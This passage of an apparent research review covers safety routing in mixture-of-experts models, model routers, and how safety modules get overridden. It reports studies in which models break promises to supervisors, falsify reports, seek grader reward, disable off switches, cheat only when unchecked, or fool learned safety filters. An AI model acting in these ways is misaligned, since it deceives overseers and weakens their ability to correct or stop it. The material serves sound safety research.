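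Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found evidence that ordinary safety training changes both the routing and the experts themselves. They trained all of OLMoE's parameters to refuse three kinds of disguised harmful request. Before training, between 10% and 47% of responses were safe, and afterwards at least 99% were. To find out how much of this improvement came from routing, they made the trained model use the original model's routing while it read each request. The share of safe responses fell to between 54% and 61%.

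That is still higher than in the original model, so training had corrected some of the experts' behaviour. The rest of the improvement depended on the new routes.

Their alternative, RASA, repeats two steps:

1. It finds the experts that run more often when a disguised request succeeds than when the model refuses a plain version of the same request. It freezes the router and trains only these experts, about 10% to 15% of each layer, to refuse.
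2. It freezes the experts and trains the router to send disguised requests along the same routes as the plain versions.

With the original routing restored, RASA's models still gave safe responses 94% to 96% of the time. The comparison favours RASA a little, because its first step trains experts with the routing fixed, whereas ordinary training lets the routing change. But a separate test supports the choice of experts: when Liang and colleagues copied only the repaired experts into the original model, the share of safe responses rose from 10% to 74%.

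After RASA training against all three disguises, Qwen3, another of the models tested, refused 24% of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 5%. Ordinary safety training led to much higher refusal rates, between 50% and 97%. Training Qwen3 with RASA on only one kind of disguise often gave little protection against the other two. Even with an extended version of RASA, about half of the attacks that adapted over a long conversation still succeeded.

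Kim and colleagues use "safety-critical experts" to mean the experts that a safe model relies on when it refuses, while Liang and colleagues use the term for experts that are unusually active when a model fails to refuse. Together, these results suggest that if safety training works partly by changing routes, and later fine-tuning shifts routes again, fine-tuning could unintentionally bring an uncorrected expert back into use. Neither group tested that sequence directly.

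### The case for topic

*RASET* (2026) concludes instead that the router picks experts by subject, and that refusal arises inside whichever experts it picks. For harmless requests, routing hardly changed between normal answers and answers in the style of a refusal. It changed a great deal when the topic switched from coding to translation, even though the model was refusing in both cases.

This seriously challenges studies that compare harmful requests with harmless ones. Requests about weapons and requests about cooking differ in topic as well as danger, so a router that responds only to topic would appear to detect harm. Marbut and colleagues' finding that routing is a poor guide to refusal also fits this view.

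Topic explains Liang and colleagues' results less well. They compared disguised and plain versions of the same harmful request, so the underlying topic was the same, and their restored-routing test changed the routes without changing the requests. The comparison in *RASET* also used harmless requests, so it bears more on how a model refuses than on how it recognises harm. The most plausible reading is that topic explains most routing, refusal depends on many parts of the network, and safety training can still work through the router when that is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

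*SEAL* (2026) proposes training safety into the shared experts, a defence that works on either view. These experts run for every token, so a change of route cannot bypass them. The method updates only the shared experts, so it doesn't disturb the routing. It can't be used on models without shared experts, such as Qwen3. A shared expert also can't block the routed experts' outputs, because the layer adds them to its own, and they may counteract it.

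### Routers that choose a whole model

Some products route between complete models. This is much closer to the selectors in modular agents, because the chosen model writes the whole answer and the product can record which one it was.

The best-known example is the router that OpenAI launched in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length before answering. Goldman (2025) described the reaction in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. Users were angry partly because they had lost some choice. Willison (2025) recorded that older models disappeared from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

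On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic model switching for people on its free and cheapest plans and gave them the fast model unless they chose otherwise, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. It had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, apparently because people preferred quick answers. The more expensive plans kept the router.

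The decision may have affected safety as well as speed. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model* reports that the router had also sent sensitive questions to the reasoning model. OpenAI said it had improved the fast model's handling of safety, which would matter more once that model answered those questions too.

Routing between models has since become a standard product for software developers. In *Model router in Foundry Models*, Microsoft was promoting new features for its version in November 2026. A month earlier, the internet company Cloudflare had released a public test version of Auto Router, described in InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Auto Router scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, then picks a model. In Cloudflare's own tests, its success rate was ten percentage points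 lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 alone, at a third of the cost.

Including stakes in the score is a sensible precaution, but stakes are hard to judge one request at a time. An agent might spend an hour on routine edits to a company's software and then be told "now run it on the live database". That request looks simple, and you can tell how much damage a mistake could do only from the earlier conversation. InfoQ reports that practitioners have raised this concern about long agent sessions.

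In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* (2026), Eisele, a software developer, is happy to hand over routine choices, but he wants to see which model the router has picked and to overrule it when the work gets stuck. A cheap model can cost more overall if he has to keep explaining and correcting, so he would rather compare models by the cost of reaching an acceptable result than by the price of each request.

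## Do competing policies form inside a network that was not built from modules?

Suppose a designer trains a single network on the sum of Deliver's and Caution's rewards. At the crowd, the network needs only the total for each action, and the robot goes around because Around has the highest total, 1.4. The network might contain nothing that corresponds to either policy, even though an observer could describe its choice as a compromise between them. The robot would go around whether the 1.4 was 0.8 plus 0.6 or 1.3 plus 0.1.

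Behaviour alone therefore can't show that a network contains a sub-policy, meaning a learned policy with its own goal that no designer built in. A convincing case needs more:

- A separable representation: researchers can find internal activity that encodes the goal, and can tell it apart from the network's other activity.
- A causal effect: changing that activity changes the network's choice of action in the way the goal predicts.
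- Goal-tracking: the behaviour keeps leading to the same goal in different situations, by different actions where necessary.

A network can meet one of these criteria and fail the others. For example, it might encode the time of day without ever using it, or have a reflex that changes its behaviour without serving any goal. Competition also requires at least two sub-policies that favour different actions in the same situation. Expert routing doesn't provide such sub-policies, because the experts share one training loss.

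### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that another team had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

The researchers took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. They tried to predict the network's choice from the distance between the corner and the cheese, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. The predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". So the choice depended on the situation, although the distances left a good deal unexplained. The network apparently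 responded to how close the cheese looked, because straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. This is odd, since the agent can't move through walls.

About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16×16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, high values marked the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network used them, Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels with copies from another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 numbers to +5.5 often sent the network to a spot with no cheese.

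Cheese-seeking meets all three criteria fairly well, though its representation is only partly separable. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese's location.

The case for a corner-seeking sub-policy is much weaker. Mini and colleagues found no circuit for it. Their edits worked best for targets near the route to the corner, so the agent still tended to move that way, but a general bias towards moving up and right would produce the same pattern without any representation of the corner. The study therefore found one sub-policy and a tendency that interferes with it, but not a second policy or an arbiter.

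*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes how a similar tendency can arise. Its agent trained in a maze with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went directly to the cheese. In the middle stage, the agent could appear to have two goals, although it had learned a crude version of one.

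### Declining by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, examines what determines whether the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. It reports that a circuit that leads the model to decline is active by default. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which inhibit this circuit, and the model answers.

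The mechanism can misfire. The name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, may be familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal to answer even when it lacks the fact it needs, so it may invent an answer. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the familiarity features while the model read a question about a made-up person, it replied that he played chess. Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and showed that they affect its behaviour too.

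This looks a lot like suppression in Brooks's robot, with the default to decline as the lower layer. It also has the same weakness as a badly chosen bid, because the signal measures how familiar a name is when it should measure whether the model knows the answer.

The circuit has a recognisable representation and a causal effect, but it doesn't clearly have a goal. It produces one kind of response, which is declining to answer. Goal-tracking would require the model to find another way to avoid answering if the usual one were unavailable, and nobody has shown that it would. The circuit seems better described as a reflex that can be switched off than as a policy.

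### Characters inside a language model

A persona would be a better candidate for a competing policy, since it can shape many kinds of answer. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes that models have high-level features for simulating personas, which sit between the input and the lower-level features that select tokens. If so, training that rewards one answer could strengthen a whole persona.

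Some direct evidence for features of this kind comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had a feature associated with toxic characters. Fine-tuning the model on bad advice in a narrow domain made the feature more active, and the model began to misbehave on unrelated questions. Strengthening the feature directly also caused misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. These results are evidence of both representation and causal effect. However, the feature controls the manner in which the model responds, and that manner can be consistent without the model having a goal.

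Traits can also spread for reasons unrelated to personas. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why developers often fail to remove a behaviour by deleting the training examples that display it. One of their seven hypotheses is that training selects a persona. For two of the behaviours they studied, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, the main cause was the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts didn't.

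### How training selects among behaviours

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a simple account of which tendencies survive training. It defines a "cognitive pattern" as a computation inside an AI model that influences the model's actions, perhaps only in some contexts. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to those actions, and it grows to the extent that the resulting behaviour causes training to reinforce the pattern.

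*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a version of this for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Leaving out the noise terms, the change in the probability p of a particular response is

Δp = η × p × f

where η is the learning rate and f reflects the rewards that the model earned. The rewards for one response also affect others, depending on how much learning from the first changes the second.

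Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator equations, to model competing species. The p on the right-hand side gives common responses an advantage. If two responses have the same f, one with a probability of 0.5 gains fifty times as much as one with a probability of 0.01, and a response the model never tries cannot gain directly.

Chance can also lead to very different results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times from the same starting point, on the same prompts in the same order, using the model's ratings of its own answers as the reward. The runs ended in noticeably different personas, including one that identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. W-learning can similarly settle on different winners depending on which module leads first. But Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project, and it doesn't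 show that the personas were already present as separate parts of the original network.

Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a model writes four kinds of answer to a coding task equally often, and two of the kinds pass the tests. Both passing kinds and one failing kind begin with a guess about what the grader checks, so 75% of the answers contain a guess. If a round of training then makes the passing kinds 20% more common and the failing kinds 20% less common, the share with a guess rises to (1.2 + 1.2 + 0.8)/4, or 80%.

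The Price equation, also from evolutionary biology, gives the same result:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here w is the factor by which training multiplies each answer's frequency, and z is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 otherwise. Cov is the covariance, which measures how far w and z rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.05. (The full equation has another term, for changes in the trait that don't come from selection.)

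*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the effect in an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. The reward depended on a hidden measure of quality. Traits that correlated positively with this measure became more common during training, even though the reward function didn't include them, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. The paper also tests the equation on small language models, using traits of both their internal activity and their answers.

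### When does seeking reward pay?

Guessing what the grader checks is an example of reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes will earn reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Enough extra diversity can make it dominant even when it starts out rarer.

As a rough calculation, suppose each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that would have succeeded by 1.1. After 100 updates in one environment, a trick that works only there and a general habit of working out what the grader wants have both grown by a factor of about 14,000, so whichever started ahead is still ahead. If the 100 updates are instead spread over 100 environments, one in each, and each environment has its own trick, then each trick grows by only 10%, while the general habit still grows by a factor of about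 14,000.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research make this kind of reasoning more formal in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their Trait Selection Decomposition splits the change in a trait's frequency into the training pressures behind it, so that researchers can quantify arguments that have mostly been qualitative. They checked the framework on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

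### Does the model side with its grader?

A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and for the other copy they claimed the reverse. The measure is

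grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the users prefer it

Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognise the test and respond accordingly.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and either users or OpenAI's leadership tended to grow during training. Gaps that didn't involve the grader stayed comparatively flat, so the later versions had not just become more obedient to whichever authority the documents described.

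The method gave a starker result when the conflict was about honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. These are the percentages of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
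| Late | 87% | 9% |

Even before training on any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so it was already behaving much as if finishing the task was what counted. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more prominent whichever side they put it on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports the same pattern in a second honesty test, where the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

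The team tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. Versions of gpt-oss-120b were trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and on short programming tasks each showed the largest gap for the party it was trained to please. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, had a gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

This is good evidence of goal-tracking, since the behaviour changed when what the model believed would earn reward changed, but it doesn't locate anything inside the network. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model might work out what a grader wants in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

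Evidence about internal activity comes from a different model, Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic found the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easy to cheat in and those that were not, and that the difference grew during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. Together, the two sets of results meet all three criteria, but no single model has been shown to meet them all.

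The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reported that it did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was a project for a training course. The two models also differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell whether the amount of training, the mix of tasks or something else explains the difference.

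### Is the competition in the network or in the description?

A sceptic can accept nearly all of these results and still deny that policies compete inside the network. The probabilities of a model's possible answers must add up to 1, so when one answer becomes more likely, others become less likely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes this kind of competition. A student model learned from a teacher that favoured one shade of red, such as crimson or vermilion, and sometimes ended up favouring a related shade over the teacher's. This competition between answers doesn't require a separate mechanism for each shade.

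The Price equation doesn't settle whether competing policies form inside a network, because it applies to any measurable trait, including whether an answer has an even number of words. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a motivation as something that "votes for actions", but says that this is only a model of the AI's inputs and outputs, and that the AI need not contain any mechanism structured like a motivation.

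Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, replies in effect that a description should be judged by its usefulness, so talk of patterns that gain and lose influence is justified if it helps researchers predict and align models. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but a useful description can still be wrong about the network's structure. For example, someone watching the delivery robot might predict every turn correctly by imagining separate Deliver and Caution policies that don't exist inside it.

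The two readings sometimes lead to different predictions. In the calculation with 100 environments, reward-seeking grew so much because every update strengthened the same habit. If "reward-seeking" were only an observer's name for 100 unconnected habits, each would grow by 10%, just as the tricks did, and varied training would give it no advantage. Researchers can also test the readings by intervening on the network. Copying the cheese channels from another maze changed where the network went, which would be hard to explain if cheese-seeking existed only in the observer's description.

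Developers may also be able to create a separation that training would not produce by itself. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheating during training and confined what the model learned from those attempts to a designated set of parameters, which they then removed. They knew which parameters to remove because they had chosen where the model would store what it learned from cheating, much as they would in an explicitly modular agent. This method could prevent even kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The detected and undetected cheating must therefore have depended on some of the same parameters. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

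## How can one module override another that protects safety?

An override occurs when the agent takes an action that its safety module would have ruled out. An inflated reward scale can cause one, but overrides can also happen when the scales match and the safety module's values are accurate. Overrides happen in five main ways. Researchers have observed some of these in trained agents, but have so far only deduced others from the rules that arbiters use.

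### Many small gains against one irreversible loss

When an arbiter adds the modules' values, Caution has to outweigh all the task modules together. The delivery robot might carry parcels for seven customers, with a Deliver module for each, and have to choose between the road and an icy path beside a canal. Each Deliver module values the path 0.2 more than the road. Caution values the road at 1 and the path at 0, because on the path the robot would slide into the canal. The seven gains add up to 1.4, which is more than Caution's difference of 1, so the robot takes the path.

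A sum treats Caution's loss of 1 as equivalent to five losses of 0.2, but the size of a loss often shows whether the agent can recover from it. Take a module that earns its reward by reaching a goal, with γ at 0.9. If a wrong turn delays it by two steps, it still gets 0.9² = 0.81 of the original value, so it loses only 19%. A module that loses everything probably has no way back. (A large one-off penalty can also produce a big loss, so this is only a clue.)

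Falling into the canal would also reduce the Deliver modules' rewards, because the robot could no longer make deliveries. Their values would reflect this if they could detect the ice, but modules usually observe only part of the world. If the accident harmed a pedestrian instead, it might never affect Deliver's rewards.

Bidding by loss and minimising the worst loss both avoid the problem, because neither adds up the Deliver modules' losses. These rules have the opposite bias because, as Humphrys notes, one loss of 0.5 counts for more than three losses of 0.3. This bias helps a module that protects against irreversible harm, but it also lets a module with a trivial goal hold up all the others.

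The argument is pure arithmetic, and how much it matters depends on how common irreversible states are. In some tasks they are hard to avoid. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test environment in which many actions could eventually lead to a trap, so there may be no completely safe policy.

### A module that is always the worst off

An arbiter can try to protect the worst-off module by picking the action whose lowest value is highest. With only Deliver and Caution at the crowd, the lowest values are 0.1 for Through, 0.6 for Around and 0.3 for Wait, so the robot sensibly goes around. Now the designer adds a Wear module, which gets a penalty of 0.2 on every step for wear on the motors. With γ at 0.9, this adds up to about −2 whatever the robot does:

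| Action | Deliver | Caution | Wear | Lowest value | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0.8 |
| Around | 0.8 | 0.6 | −2.02 | −2.02 | 0.3 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 | −2.01 | −2.01 | 0.7 |

The wear module now has the lowest score under every action, so its scores alone determine the choice, and the robot goes through the crowd to save 0.01 of wear. Minimising the worst loss still selects Around, because the wear penalty is the same for every action and cancels out.

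An arbiter that compares losses can also choose badly if it uses the wrong ones. Humphrys considers a rule that searches the whole table for the largest loss any module could suffer and gives that module control. In his example, two modules would each lose 1 if the other chose the action, so one of them wins. But under another action no module would lose more than 0.3, and the loss the rule guards against would never have happened.

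A veto with a fixed threshold has a similar weakness, since a steady bonus to Caution could lift every action above the threshold. These failures all follow from the rules, so a designer can check for them on paper before building anything.

### Danger outside the safety module's view

A task module can also lead the agent into danger that the safety module cannot detect. For example, the robot may approach a blind corner at 3 metres per second. With the same dry-weather brakes as before, it needs 4.5 metres to stop. Caution detects nobody, so it values every speed equally and bids nothing. If the robot then turns the corner and a person is 3 metres ahead, it cannot stop in time.

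Caution's bid may still be zero if it rates all collisions as equally bad, because braking is then no better than carrying on and Caution loses nothing by giving up control. If its values depend on impact speed, it will bid for braking, which cuts that speed from 3 metres per second to about 1.7. That reduction is worthwhile, but Caution needed control before the corner to avoid the collision.

A safety module also has to learn from the states the agent visits. As Deliver improves, it may go faster or take new routes, and Caution's estimates are little more than guesses in situations it has rarely trained on. A safe agent also has few near misses, and a neural network that rarely trains on them can forget what it learned from them.

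Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, guard against both problems. Their safety module learns from a large store of past experience that includes old violations and near misses. A backup policy also takes control in some training runs, so that the module has data on what the backup's actions lead to. The module estimates the worst harm ahead:

Q(s, a) = max( h(s), min Q(s′, b) )

Here h(s) measures how unsafe state s is, with values above zero counting as violations, and the minimum is taken over the next actions b. A filter network is then meant to change the task policy's action as little as possible while keeping this value at or below zero. If no action achieves that, the filter favours the one with the least predicted harm.

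In a simulated walking task, a humanoid robot with a safety filter had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without the filter. In another task, robots that were pushed hard learned to give up their balance and fall away from a person. Zhang and colleagues caution that the learned value is a practical estimate and not a proof of safety.

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), Oh, Nguyen and colleagues show that errors in learned safety estimates let real violations through. They trained a simulated car on two tasks with two kinds of safety filter. One used a learned network to judge whether the car was still safe, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than ordinary training did. The other simulated whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, and it allowed none in five training runs on each task.

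More data would improve a learned safety module, but *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a shield that keeps learning must also explore beyond the actions it currently allows, which gives up some safety to gain information. Where data are scarce, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding* falls back on a baseline policy that has its own shield. For agents with unreliable sensors, *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a shield that bases its decision on a set of states the agent might be in. The full shield grows exponentially with the number of categories that the sensors distinguish, so it may take less computation to build only the needed parts while the agent runs.

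A safety shield can also intervene too late. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most shields that check actions at the last moment don't intervene until the agent is about to do something unsafe. If a robot has already turned a blind corner by then, no fallback can stop it in time.

### A controller with no reason to call on safety

If a learned selector's reward leaves out safety, training gives it no incentive to choose Caution, and giving safety some weight may not be enough. Suppose the selector's reward is Deliver's reward plus Caution's multiplied by a weight w. At the crowd, obeying Deliver is worth 1.0 + 0.1w and obeying Caution is worth 0.3 + 0.9w, so Caution is worth more only if w is above 0.875. With a weight of 0.8, the robot would still go through the crowd even though the reward includes safety.

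Something similar happened under bidding in Humphrys's test with food and a predator. When the overall score counted food most heavily, the search weakened the predator module.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Selection as Power*, show that a selector can learn to pick one favourite almost every time. Their selector chose among seven simulated financial agents and received a reward of 1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. At the higher of two learning rates, the probability of picking the favourite rose over 250 steps from about 0.26 to 1.00 in fraud detection and from about 0.27 to 0.99 in payments monitoring. In financial reporting, it rose only to 0.44.

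When the researchers limited how far the selector could concentrate its choices, the first two figures stopped at 0.94 and 0.95, with almost no loss of reward. This limit would do little for Caution, because the other six agents had to share the remaining 5% or 6%, and a delivery robot needs Caution near crowds, not on a few random steps. None of the seven agents was responsible for safety, so the experiment demonstrates lock-in, but the loss of a safety module is only an inference from it.

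Even with a good reward, a controller that rarely calls on Caution can fail to learn when to do so. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found this pattern in language-model agents that had to decide whether to abandon a familiar action. Reinforcement learning made the models switch more often where switching helped. But when the training data contained few examples of switching, the models did not learn that it helped, and they switched even less. Training the controller on many crowds would help. A designer could also take the decision away from the controller by giving Caution a veto.

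### A robot that learns to stay indoors

The fifth route is the task policy's learning. When a safety module or a person replaces its action, the task policy gets data on what happened next. It may learn to ignore the replacement, rely on it, or avoid situations where it occurs.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes. The person wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns also changed which task it prefers.

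Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

policy followed = θ I(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θ I(s)) × own policy

I(s) sets when an interruption should start, for example when someone presses a button, and θ is the probability that the agent then obeys. A learner is safely interruptible if it ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), presents safe interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, which also includes helping operators to correct or replace the agent.

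Interruptions don't bias the policy that Q-learning eventually learns, because its update doesn't depend on the action the agent takes next. They can bias standard Sarsa, because its update includes actions that an interruption forces on the agent. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

The drawback of the guarantee for Q-learning is that it requires some interruptions to fail. If they always succeeded, the agent might never find out what its own choice would have led to, so θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration.

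The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with irreversible mistakes. For those environments, Orseau and Armstrong compare the learner with the best policy starting from whatever state the learner has reached. An agent that has already destroyed something could therefore meet their definition, as long as it acts well from then on.

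### Which learners respond to corrections?

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions, including one that inspects the whole policy. In their main test, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. It can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honesty earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploitation earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks whether its policy would exploit the flaw in the simulation. If it would, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

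| Learning method | Where it goes | In the simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Honest | Exploits | 3 |

Each method's behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs. Virtual Sarsa updates its values with the next action its policy would choose, so like Q-learning it ignores the supervisor and gets caught every time. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually carried out, so it takes the supervisor into account and goes where there is no supervision. Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward, found a policy that behaves well when the supervisor checks it and cheats otherwise.

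Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that these methods may be the best choice because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. The method that earned the most reward deceives the supervisor, and a designer who compared the methods by reward alone would choose it.

A learning method that ignores a supervisor's corrections can also ignore damage the agent does to itself. In a second pair of tests, one agent could disable its off switch, and another could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made its later movements unreliable. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't account for changes to their actions in either test, so they left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies accounted for the changes in both, so they avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

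This creates a problem for an agent that adds its modules' values. The modules need Sarsa, because Q-learning gives each one wrong estimates of future reward. But if they learn from the action that the shield allows, they will also learn to avoid the shield. They could instead learn from the action that the arbiter chose before the shield changed it, which would be a modular form of Virtual Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover only single learners, so this remains a suggestion.

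W-learning combines the two responses. A module's Q-values don't depend on which module was in control, but its bids do, so Deliver can learn to outbid Caution from being overruled.

Several learners in one system can also disturb one another. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017) found conditions that are sufficient for safe interruptibility when learners learn about everyone's actions together, but not when each learns independently. Their remedy is for independent learners to detect interruptions and drop the affected observations. However, Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted experience can itself introduce bias.

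### Training with the filter switched on

Many roboticists want the task policy to take account of the safety filter. A policy that ignores it may repeatedly propose the same unsafe action, which makes the robot jerk back and forth at the edge of what the filter allows. In Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig's *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), a small drone trained without a filter followed its path badly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

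Oh and colleagues prove that if the filter blocks every action that could lead to disaster and no others, a policy that is optimal with the filter on performs as well as the best safe policy. This requires the agent to start in a safe state and keep the same filter after training. In their car tests, policies trained with filters earned at least as much reward as policies trained without them.

It is important to keep the filter because an agent can come to depend on it, as it can on a shield. However, *Conformal Safety Shielding* mentions that designers may discard a shield after training.

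Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, tested a common remedy for this dependence, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

w × (proposed action − safe action)²

If the highest safe speed is 1 metre per second and w is 1, proposed speeds of 1.1, 2 and 5 receive penalties of 0.01, 1 and 16, even though the filter reduces all three to 1. In tests with A2C, a method whose policies choose actions partly at random, the penalty greatly improved performance at balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor, and slightly improved it at managing a building's energy use. It slightly worsened performance in a navigation task where the shortest route passed close to obstacles, so the best action was often near the limit.

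Other recent tests show policies adapting to their filters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a filter for a drifting car made fewer corrections as training went on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trained robots to play a touchdown game with the same filter they would later use, and reports that the robots learned strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

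Whether a policy adapts to a safety module's corrections can depend on which action the training software records. Langlois and Everitt explain that if the software records the action the policy proposed, the correction looks like part of the world, and even Q-learning will take account of it. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its policy on the proposed action, with a penalty for corrections, and trains its model of the world on the executed action. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the value network on the executed action. These choices influence whether an agent will try to get around its safety module.

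Adapting to a perfect filter is harmless because everything it allows is safe, but a policy that searches for higher reward may find the gaps in an imperfect one. Langlois and Everitt describe an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. The case for training with the filter on is therefore strongest when engineers can verify the filter, and weakest when the filter is a neural network or a busy human overseer.

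### A safety lead in a team of agents

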